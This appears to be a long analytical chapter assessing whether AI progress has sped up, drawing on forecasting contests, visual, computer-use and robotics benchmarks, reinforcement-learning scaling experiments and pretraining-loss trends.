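OpenAI's largest release came closer to a proper trial because the number of attempts is known. In October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly after a single prompt, so it made at least some progress on about 9% of them. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which hardly changes the total.

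Measuring a rate of progress from that 9% would require testing older and newer models on the same list of problems with the same budget. Newer models could have been trained on the published solutions, so a fair test would now have to use only the problems that remain open.

Epoch AI has built a smaller test of this kind. FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean within a fixed budget, according to Burnham in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%, henry reports. This score can't be compared with the 9% on OpenAI's list, because the Erdős test counts only complete, computer-checked solutions. It also leaves out every Erdős problem that AI had solved by August, so the first scores were bound to be low. The test will give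 evidence about the pace of progress once several generations of models have tried the same list.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Unlike the mathematical results, forecasting contests are repeated every season, and the organisers record every attempt. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, asks AI systems and people about events that have not happened yet, so nobody can leak the answers. Questions have covered the price of petrol and the number of cars Tesla would deliver. The questions change every season, but professionals answer the same ones as the bots, which partly corrects for a season with unusually hard questions.

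Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one and those of ten professionals into another. It chooses the ten bots by their results on separate questions, so that they don't get credit for lucky guesses in the comparison itself. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(probability from bots / probability from professionals),

where both probabilities are those given to the outcome that occurred. An average score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. At −1, the difference is about 1%.

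| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes 0 |

The professionals' lead fell from 20 points to 0.26 in about a year. This is strong evidence that the bots improved, since the interval for spring 2026 doesn't overlap with the interval for either of the first two seasons of 2025. But the 20-point gap was the bots' worst result, and bad luck may have contributed to it. Metaculus notes that the bots' true score could have been about −15 in all four early seasons. If so, the bots made no progress against professionals for a year and then nearly caught up.

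The timing of the improvement is unclear because there was no comparison with professionals between June 2025 and January 2026. The gap could have closed steadily over those months or suddenly near the end. The latest season doesn't clarify the timing. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the change from spring to summer 2026 was well within the range of chance. The six seasons are hard to reconcile with a constant rate of improvement since 2024, but they are equally consistent with a single jump and a faster trend.

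Better harnesses seem to explain part of the gain. Metaculus also runs simple bots that search the news and give every model the same prompt. The best of these ranked first among all bots in early 2025 and second that spring, but only 18th in spring 2026. Among the simple bots that season, OpenAI's o3, then about a year old, scored 8.5. The best newer model, GPT-5.1, scored 11.3, a difference that chance could explain. A year of new models had therefore brought little measurable progress when the prompt stayed the same.

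The winning bots used more elaborate research and combined several forecasts. Nine of the ten best-placed developers who answered Metaculus's survey had also used a newer model, GPT-5.4, so it is hard to separate the effects of better software from those of a better model.

AI also comes close to the best human forecasters in other contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In Metaculus's own comparison that summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

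Even if models keep improving at the same rate, AI may not take a large lead in future seasons, because some events are close to unpredictable. Once both teams have used the available information, neither can gain much on the other. This seems to be happening already. The spring 2026 interval is less than half as wide as the one for April to June 2025, with almost the same number of questions, so the two teams' scores on individual questions had become much more alike. The questions may also have left less room for disagreement, which would have narrowed the gap even if the bots had not improved.

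## Tests with images, video and robots

The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 comes mainly from mathematics and programming. Tests with images, video and robots help check whether progress sped up more broadly. If reasoning models made AI progress faster in general, visual and physical skills should also have started improving faster. If the gains came mostly from training on problems with answers a computer can check, those skills may have kept improving at the same rate as before.

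### How pictures reach a language model

An encoder cuts a picture into small squares and converts them into numbers for the language model. For video, the software usually picks out still frames, perhaps one per second, and treats each as a picture.

If an event falls between two video frames, or the encoder blurs the point where two lines on a graph cross, the model can't recover that detail by reasoning for longer. Image captions, a common source of training data, also tend to describe only the gist of a picture. They may mention a clock on the wall but rarely give the time it shows. As a result, a model can misread a circuit diagram even when it can explain how to read one.

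*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when testing five Claude models in six everyday situations. When the situation was described in text, the models nearly always acted safely and honestly. When they had to control a simulated robot in the same situation, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this is not a real-world rate, but it shows that a text-only test may reveal little about how a model behaves when it has to see its surroundings.

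### Exam questions with figures

The best-known visual test, MMMU, appeared in November 2023. It has about 11,500 college-level questions with figures such as medical scans, chemical structures and sheet music. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored about 56% at launch, and human experts scored between 76% and 89%.

Models could answer some MMMU questions from the text alone, because the wording or the answer options revealed the answer. MMMU-Pro, released in September 2024, removed many of these questions and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o scored 69% on MMMU but 52% on MMMU-Pro. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 81% on MMMU-Pro.

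These scores show little sign of a speed-up. The log-odds on MMMU rose by about 0.55 in the six months between GPT-4V and GPT-4o. The log-odds on MMMU-Pro rose by about 1.4 in the 18 months between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. Both gains are roughly 1 per year. The comparison uses two different tests and only three models, so it can't rule out a moderate change in either direction, but it shows no clear doubling of the rate like the one on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

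Newer scores may not settle the question, because the test items have been public for years and a model that has memorized an answer doesn't need the image. According to hugobowne's *Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company left out MMMU-Pro because it could not resolve concerns that the model had seen the test items in training.

MMMU's college questions test both knowledge and visual perception. BLINK, from April 2024, focuses on perception, with tasks such as judging which of two points in a photo is closer to the camera. People scored about 96% and GPT-4V scored 51%, while guessing would score 38%. VSI-Bench, from December 2024, asks about distances, sizes and routes in videos of rooms. People scored about 79%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. GPT-4V was 20 points behind the weakest group of experts on MMMU but 45 points behind ordinary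 people on BLINK, so early models were much further behind in perception than in academic knowledge.

### Operating a computer

OSWorld, also from April 2024, tests whether a model can use ordinary software. Its 369 tasks include correcting a spreadsheet and changing a browser setting. The model looks at the screen, moves the mouse and types, and a program checks the resulting files and settings, which leaves little room for guessing. Some test setups also supply a written description of the screen, so a model without vision can attempt the tasks. The best model at launch used such a description.

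People completed about 72% of the OSWorld tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* puts their median time at about 112 seconds and the best AI score at the time of writing at a little over 40%. R&D World (2026) lists later scores on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test.

| Date | Version | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Original | 12% | -2.0 |
| Spring 2025 | Original | About 42% | -0.3 |
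| April 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 85.4% | 1.8 |

The gain was 1.7 in the first year and 2.1 in the second. That is a slight speed-up at most, and the corrections to the test could account for it. The first score dates from only five months before o1, so the record provides almost no evidence of the pace before reasoning models.

Progress then appeared to stall. Claude Mythos 5 scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified in June 2026, no better than Mythos Preview in April, though that score may be near the test's ceiling. On a newer version, OSWorld 2.1, Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89% with partial credit and 55% under strict scoring, two points above the best earlier Claude model on each measure. The strict score leaves plenty of room for improvement, so saturation doesn't explain the small gain. Other recent gains were larger. In July 2026, Anthropic named computer use as one of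 the areas where Claude Opus 5 had improved most over Opus 4.8.

### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tried to put such different skills on one scale. METR took published scores on nine benchmarks, estimated how long people need for the tasks, and calculated each model's 50% horizon. For self-driving, it used records from Tesla drivers.

| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
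|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla self-driving | Measured from driver takeovers | About 20 months |
| Video questions | No meaningful horizon | Not applicable |

Computer use was therefore far behind but improving at about the same pace. A 50-fold gap equals between five and six doublings, or almost two years of progress at one doubling every four months. METR also put the lag at about two years.

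Inaccurate mouse clicks seemed to explain part of the gap. OSWorld examined 550 failed attempts and found such clicks in more than 75%, often after the model had written a sound plan. But models were about as far behind on WebArena, a test of using websites in which they could read the page's underlying text, so trouble seeing the screen can't have been the whole problem.

The growth rate for OSWorld depends heavily on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR had only overall scores, so it assumed the same relationship as on its software tasks, where doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. On that assumption, the rise from 42% to 85.4% between spring 2025 and April 2026 amounts to about three and a half doublings in the length of task AI can complete, or one every three months or so. That would match the recent pace in software. If the true slope for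 computer use were twice as steep, the same scores would imply a doubling only every six or seven months.

Self-driving was the clear exception, with a horizon that doubled every 20 months. That multiplies the horizon by about 1.5 a year, compared with eight for a doubling every four months. METR estimated the horizon from the average time Tesla's system drove before the driver had to take over. If the risk of a takeover is constant, the 50% horizon is that average multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, so one takeover an hour gives a horizon of 42 minutes. The records come from one company, whose drivers may switch the system on mainly where they expect it to work. METR thought Tesla's competitor Waymo was probably far ahead but lacked the data to include it.

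Video didn't fit the method. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because a longer video doesn't make a question much harder. A question about an hour-long video may depend on only a few seconds of it. METR tested GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions with the relevant segments marked, and found that the length of those segments also made little or no difference.

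METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But it warned that people may build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, which would make progress look faster than it is across all skills. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that hardly appear in any of the nine benchmarks.

### General models control robots

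Until recently, the most capable robot controllers were models built specifically to control robots. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. It learns to do this largely from recordings of people operating robots. Researchers had connected general language models to robots for years, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues report that models such as Claude and GPT began to succeed at this work only in the past year.

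*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that can compare both kinds. A simulated two-armed robot has to complete 42 tasks, such as inserting tubes into narrow holes, sorting objects, or picking out an object that matches one it saw earlier on a conveyor belt. The benchmark reports a success rate and a score that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

In July 2026, the best of 30 specialised systems had a success rate of 8.8% and a score of 13.1. Human experts controlling the simulated robot remotely had a success rate of 76.0% and a score of 80.4. When the researchers changed the lighting, background and clutter, the leading system's score on one group of tasks fell from 22.0 to 1.6. On tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, every system succeeded less than 2% of the time.

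Four months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that Fable 5.2 also beat the other frontier models on the same harness and most systems built specifically for robots.

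The word "most" is puzzling because 64.9% is five times the best specialised score in July. Either at least one specialised system improved enormously in four months, or Anthropic's comparison differs from the July leaderboard in its tasks or scoring. It is unclear whether 64.9% is a success rate or a score with partial credit, but on either measure it is below the human experts and far above the July record.

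General models may do well because they understand instructions and unfamiliar scenes better than a system trained on a few thousand recordings. An earlier experiment, described in The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, supports this. A general model wrote code to move a robot, and the system did about as well as a leading specialised model when objects were moved, and better when instructions were reworded.

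A second test confirms that the autumn's gains were not peculiar to RoboDojo. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a model writes code to control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. It gets five practice runs per task, keeps only its notes and code, and then faces ten new scenes. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, gives these scores out of 100, which include partial credit:

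| Company | Earlier model | Later model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 46.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 71.0 | 24.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1, 29.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 57.5 | 28.4 |

The models were much better at navigating than at controlling the robot's hands. All nine earned full marks for steering through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers.

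### How much the controls matter

In the humanoid test, a separate program keeps the robot balanced. Without such help, general models do far worse. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models with several levels of control, from setting the force of each motor to giving steering commands to a trained controller. Models that commanded each movement of a robot arm completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

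Even these results overstate the models' ability to control robots, because the researchers paused the simulation while each model generated its next command. Controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce fewer than one every two seconds.

Better control software can improve a robot's results without any change to the model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which a version of OpenAI's Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With its original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With new software that let it send several commands at once and adjust the speed, it succeeded in all ten and took 4 minutes. RoboDojo scores for general models are therefore comparable only when the harness is the same, as it was for the frontier models in Anthropic's comparison.

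Berman and colleagues ran successive versions of Claude through the same tests, which gives the longest record for general models. The combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 0.389 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The rise was uneven. In tests of steering a four-legged robot, scores jumped between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, stayed roughly level through Opus 4.7, and jumped again with Mythos Preview.

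During the level stretch, gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Opus 4.7 did 24 points better than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, but the score for getting around invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%. In simpler control problems, the first attempts of old and new models were often about equally good, but the newer models gained more from seeing what had gone wrong, which is an improvement in planning.

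### Real robots

Simulation leaves out much of what makes robots fail, such as friction and imprecise motors. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes three coding agents that each developed a way for a robot to push a T-shaped block into position. All three methods worked in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. In July, the best specialised system succeeded 12.8% of the time on RoboDojo's 18 real-world tasks, while human operators always succeeded. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that robots complete 12% of real household tasks.

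General models have made faster progress in programming robots. In June 2026, Anthropic repeated an experiment from less than a year earlier in which teams of people had programmed a robot dog. Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest team at finishing the tasks the teams had completed. It still struggled to make the dog move a beach ball precisely.

ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from a robotics conference in November 2026, found substantial gains in benchmark scores since the previous year but described general-purpose robots as a long way off. One roboticist told its reporters that a perfect robot "brain" would be only about 20% of the way to real impact. Even much faster progress in models could therefore make little difference for now to what robots do.

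### Whether these skills sped up too

The 2024 speed-up is hard to find in visual tests. MMMU has a few scores from before reasoning models and shows no clear change of pace. OSWorld and the robot tests started too late to show one. METR found that AI improved about as fast at computer use as at software tasks, which is consistent with a general speed-up but also with quick progress in both all along.

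These tests give only weak support to the second claimed speed-up, at Anthropic since October 2025. Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on RoboDojo but barely improved on OSWorld 2.1. On the humanoid test, OpenAI's gain over the same autumn was almost as large as Anthropic's, which suggests that both gains came from something both companies were doing. General models have at most two rounds of scores on RoboDojo and the humanoid test, too few to tell a jump from a lasting change of rate. The longer record from Berman and colleagues stops at Mythos Preview and rises too unevenly to settle the matter.

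Researchers could fill part of this gap by running every available Claude and GPT model released since 2024 on RoboDojo's public simulated tasks, using the same harness for all of them. Early models might all score close to zero, as they did on the hardest planning problems, but the partial-credit score should separate some of them. The results would show whether Fable 5.2's 64.9% continued an existing trend or broke from it.

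## Experiments on what reinforcement learning and longer thinking add

Benchmark records show when progress sped up in 2024 but not why, because companies expanded reinforcement learning (RL) and let models reason for longer at about the same time. Training experiments can vary these one at a time. Knowing the cause helps predict future progress, because a gain that depends on multiplying the budget for one stage of training will run out sooner than a gain from better methods.

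### One training update

DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, was the first openly described case of such training, in which each update compares several attempts at the same problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the usual formula, in which every attempt gets a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

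In the earlier example, two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update raises or lowers the probability of every token in an attempt in proportion to its advantage. Other results give different advantages:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
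|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The update reinforces a successful attempt most strongly when successes are rare. All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so the update also reinforces any wrong steps in an attempt that still succeeded. Over many problems this should average out, because wrong steps appear more often in failed attempts.

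The algorithm also limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model. It compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and stops reinforcing the token once the ratio passes a limit. If the limit is 1.28, the algorithm stops reinforcing a token that started at 10% once its probability passes 12.8%.

Reinforcement learning provides little feedback for the compute it uses. In pre-training, every token of text provides feedback. In the standard set-up that Khatri and colleagues used, a model made 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt could contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning but received a single score.

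### How scores rise with more training

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single AI chip, to measure what this kind of training achieves. In most of the experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and tested the model on them after every 100 updates. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

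R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the model's score after it has used an amount C of computing power, and R₀ is its starting score. A is the ceiling on the score, C_mid is the amount of computing power that produces half of the total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve.

In one comparison, the researchers' best recipe had a steepness B of about 2. With that value, the model has made 9% of its eventual gain when computing power C is about a third of C_mid, and 91% when C is about three times C_mid. Most of the improvement therefore comes within one tenfold increase in computing power, and the next tenfold increase adds little.

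Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results of the second 50,000. The fitted ceiling for their recipe, ScaleRL, was 61%, with a margin of about 2 points.

The 61% ceiling is a real plateau, because many hard problems remain, but it applies only to one model and one recipe. In an early version of the recipe, storing the numbers in the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL computing power. Many other choices, such as how to scale the advantages, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

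These results partly support Ge and colleagues, who forecast a plateau by assuming that reasoning training follows an S-curve. An individual training run follows this pattern, but they drew a single S-curve for the whole industry, and a company that improves its training recipe or its base model starts a new curve with a higher ceiling.

A performance ceiling is also hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler law in which each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, because the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Predictions for up to about twice the computing power were very reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning.

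Khatri and colleagues predicted results only up to about three times the computing power used for their fit. According to their paper, OpenAI increased the computing power for reinforcement learning more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Published experiments therefore don't show whether another increase of that size would keep improving performance or reach a ceiling.

Another limitation is that the 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. When the researchers trained on small batches, scores on these problems kept rising after scores on other tests had stopped. Part of the improvement shown by a smooth training curve can therefore come from getting better at one kind of problem.

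### New abilities or greater reliability

An RL update can strengthen only what the model already does some of the time. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed about 15% of the time, and training can build on that success. If the chance is 0.01%, only about one in 600 groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. RL might therefore make models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without teaching them to solve anything new.

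Comparing single attempts can't show whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem on one attempt from 1% to 90%. The original model could already solve that problem, and had a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts. A fair test is to give both models many attempts and check whether the trained one solves problems that the original never does.

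Khatri and colleagues measured average success, so their results don't answer the question. They cite the ProRL experiment, which trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 updates on a mix of reasoning tasks. The model learned solution strategies that its base model lacked, and it rivalled larger models on some benchmarks. But a model that small may have had more left to learn than a frontier model does.

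Reinforcement learning could plausibly produce new abilities in stages. Practice on easier problems can teach a model to test special cases or go back after a mistake, and these habits can raise its chance of solving a harder problem from 0.01% to 1%. The model then starts to solve the harder problem sometimes, and training can reinforce those successes. Pathways AI's *Glimpses of AI Progress* reports that DeepSeek-R1 similarly goes back and reconsiders when it writes a story, although its reasoning training didn't cover stories. This suggests that the habits spread beyond mathematics, but not that they improve the stories.

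Even if RL only made models more reliable, it could let them finish much longer tasks. In the Tower of Hanoi example, a model that made errors on 0.1% of moves instead of 1% could complete plans ten times as long with the same 50% success rate. These gains would end once the model could do on the first try everything its base model could do in many tries. After that, progress would depend on better base models.

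### Longer thinking and its cost

Developers can also raise a model's scores without more training by letting it reason for longer. On ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. That difference is 2.1 in log-odds, about two-thirds of the 3.0 difference between the previous model's 7.8% and Astra's best score. But even at its lowest setting, Astra scored more than twice as high as the previous model, so the extra reasoning doesn't explain the whole advance.

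Longer reasoning and RL also depend on each other, so any division of the gains between them is partly arbitrary. In the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, a higher token limit raised the model's performance ceiling only because the model had enough training to use the extra tokens.

If recent progress came mostly from using more computing power per task, it would eventually become too expensive to continue. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this is probably not the case. A reader commenting on the article suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of task they can finish.

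Comparing cost with task length makes sense because people also charge more for longer tasks. Suppose a model does a one-hour task for $5 and a person charges $100. If the model's cost doubles each time the task length doubles, it stays at 5% of the person's. If it quadruples instead, a 32-hour task costs $5,120 with the model and $3,200 with the person. Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so going from one hour to 32 would take about 20 months. A trend that depended on quadrupling costs would therefore soon stop being useful, unless prices per token fell fast enough to compensate.

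### Separating base models from later training

Companies measure the quality of a base model, before any RL, by how well it predicts text that wasn't in its training data. The pre-training loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

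In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this measure leaves out everything a model gains from RL. He sees this as a drawback for anyone who wants to limit AI development by setting a limit on loss. But it is an advantage for explaining past progress, because if two models have the same loss and different benchmark scores, the difference must come mostly from later training and longer reasoning.

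Kaplan's comparison includes four OpenAI models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives their losses and their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, released 11 months later, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The effect was smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

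An independent index places the models in nearly the same relative positions. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 1.77, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, o1 scores 2.28 and o3 scores 2.51. GPT-4.5 is therefore 43% of the way from GPT-4o to o3, compared with 45% on AECI, and o1 is about 70% of the way on both. Ho and colleagues also found a formula that links their scale to METR's time horizons. By that formula, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 corresponds to a horizon about 15 times as long.

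This is the best evidence that reasoning training and longer thinking caused much of the rapid progress of 2024 and early 2025. It can't separate their effects, because o3 had more RL than GPT-4o and also wrote far more before answering. It also covers only a few models from two companies, so it can't show that the same was true everywhere.

### The argument that the speed-up was temporary

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the 2024 speed-up roughly coincided with growing use of RL. RL started as a very small share of training, so companies could increase it many times over at little extra cost. They can't keep doing so once RL makes up a large share of training.

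DeepSeek's figures show why. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, which was 3.75% of the computing power used for pre-training. If pre-training costs 100 units, further increases in RL look like this:

| | Pre-training | RL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 100 | 3.75 | 103.75 |
| Ten times as much RL | 100 | 37.5 | 137.5 |
| A hundred times as much RL | 100 | 375 | 475 |

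The first tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute by a third. The second multiplies that new total by about three and a half. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as the whole training budget.

If the computing power used for RL grew more slowly, progress would slow under either scaling law. Under the simpler law, the gain depends on the logarithm of computing power, so if computing power grew tenfold one year and fourfold the next, RL would add 40% less in the second year. Under the S-curve, the gain could shrink much more for a company that kept the same training recipe.

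OpenAI made its tenfold increase between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar one between Grok 3 and Grok 4, both by mid-2025. If nothing else had changed, progress should have started to return to its old rate in 2026.

Progress has stayed faster than it was before April 2024. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line since September 2024. At the rate from before April 2024, the top score would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 160 by early November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, or perhaps 171 after allowing for changes to the scale, so the actual gain was at least twice as large. METR's time horizons also kept growing quickly in early 2026, although the estimates for the newest models are very uncertain.

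These results rule out a general slowdown by late 2026, but RL's own contribution could still have slowed. Other gains, most likely from better base models, may have made up for it.

### Base models improved again in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining losses for 13 models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, then changed little until the end of 2025. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to these losses. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

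At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate. OpenAI reports that its models began to produce major mathematical results when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and it expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Mowshowitz doubts that the mathematical results show a causal link with loss, since a model's loss and its other abilities all tend to improve over time.

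The ratio of seven depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released within about a year of each other, but by only about 0.01 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. The pace of 2026 is very fast compared with those two years but less unusual compared with 2022 and 2023.

The slow period may look slower than it was because OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens for the same text, the same total uncertainty would mean more uncertainty per token, and a model with GPT-4's score of 0.91 would score about 0.96. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. But a switch in 2024 can't by itself explain a bend in 2026.

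The test text is a more serious problem. It comes from OpenAI's own code, so more training on code could lower the loss without an equal gain on other kinds of writing. Microsoft's MAI-2 base model, tested on the same text with the same tokenizer, had a loss of 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's and well below GPT-4.5's. This makes it less likely that the low loss comes from a quirk of OpenAI's training, but it is still little evidence about text other than code.

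Equal falls in loss may not mean equal gains in ability either. Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. OpenAI expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, with each small reduction bringing a larger improvement in ability. Ability could therefore be improving at an accelerating rate even if the line on this scale is straight, and it could keep improving even if the line flattens.

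Faster improvement in base models has not yet brought an equally large speed-up in OpenAI's benchmark scores. The company's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which was released seven months after the bend in the loss. If base models contributed more in the second period, later training may have contributed less, as the argument from a low base predicts. But the second period includes six months before the bend, and a lower loss on code may matter less than it seems.

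Companies could test this by repeating Kaplan's comparison for 2026. If two models with the same loss, released a year apart, differed much less than GPT-4o and o3 did, RL would be contributing less than before. If they differed as much, the argument from a low base would be wrong even in its narrower form.

### Better algorithms or more computing power

The argument from a low base assumes that progress is limited mainly by how much computing power companies can use for training. Better algorithms ease that limit by reducing the computing power needed to reach the same ability. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations one year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after.

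We can also use the estimate to compare algorithms with spending. If a company's training runs grow fourfold in a year and its algorithms improve sixfold, the effect is the same as using 24 times as much computing power with the old algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 56% of that growth, and at the same rate of improvement they account for more than half whenever training runs grow less than sixfold a year.

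Kaplan, of Anthropic, similarly writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and IT之家 reports that many took far fewer. Some of these models set new records. According to Kaplan, outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high.

Those overestimates could affect measures of efficiency. If outsiders overestimated every model's computing power by the same factor, correcting the error would not change the estimated growth rate of efficiency. If they overestimated it mainly for recent models, efficiency has grown faster than the estimates suggest, because those models reached their scores with less computing power than people thought.

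Computing power still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies find better algorithms by running experiments. A smaller final training run can follow many trials that use a lot of computing power. The 400,000 GPU-hours behind ScaleRL are a small-scale example.

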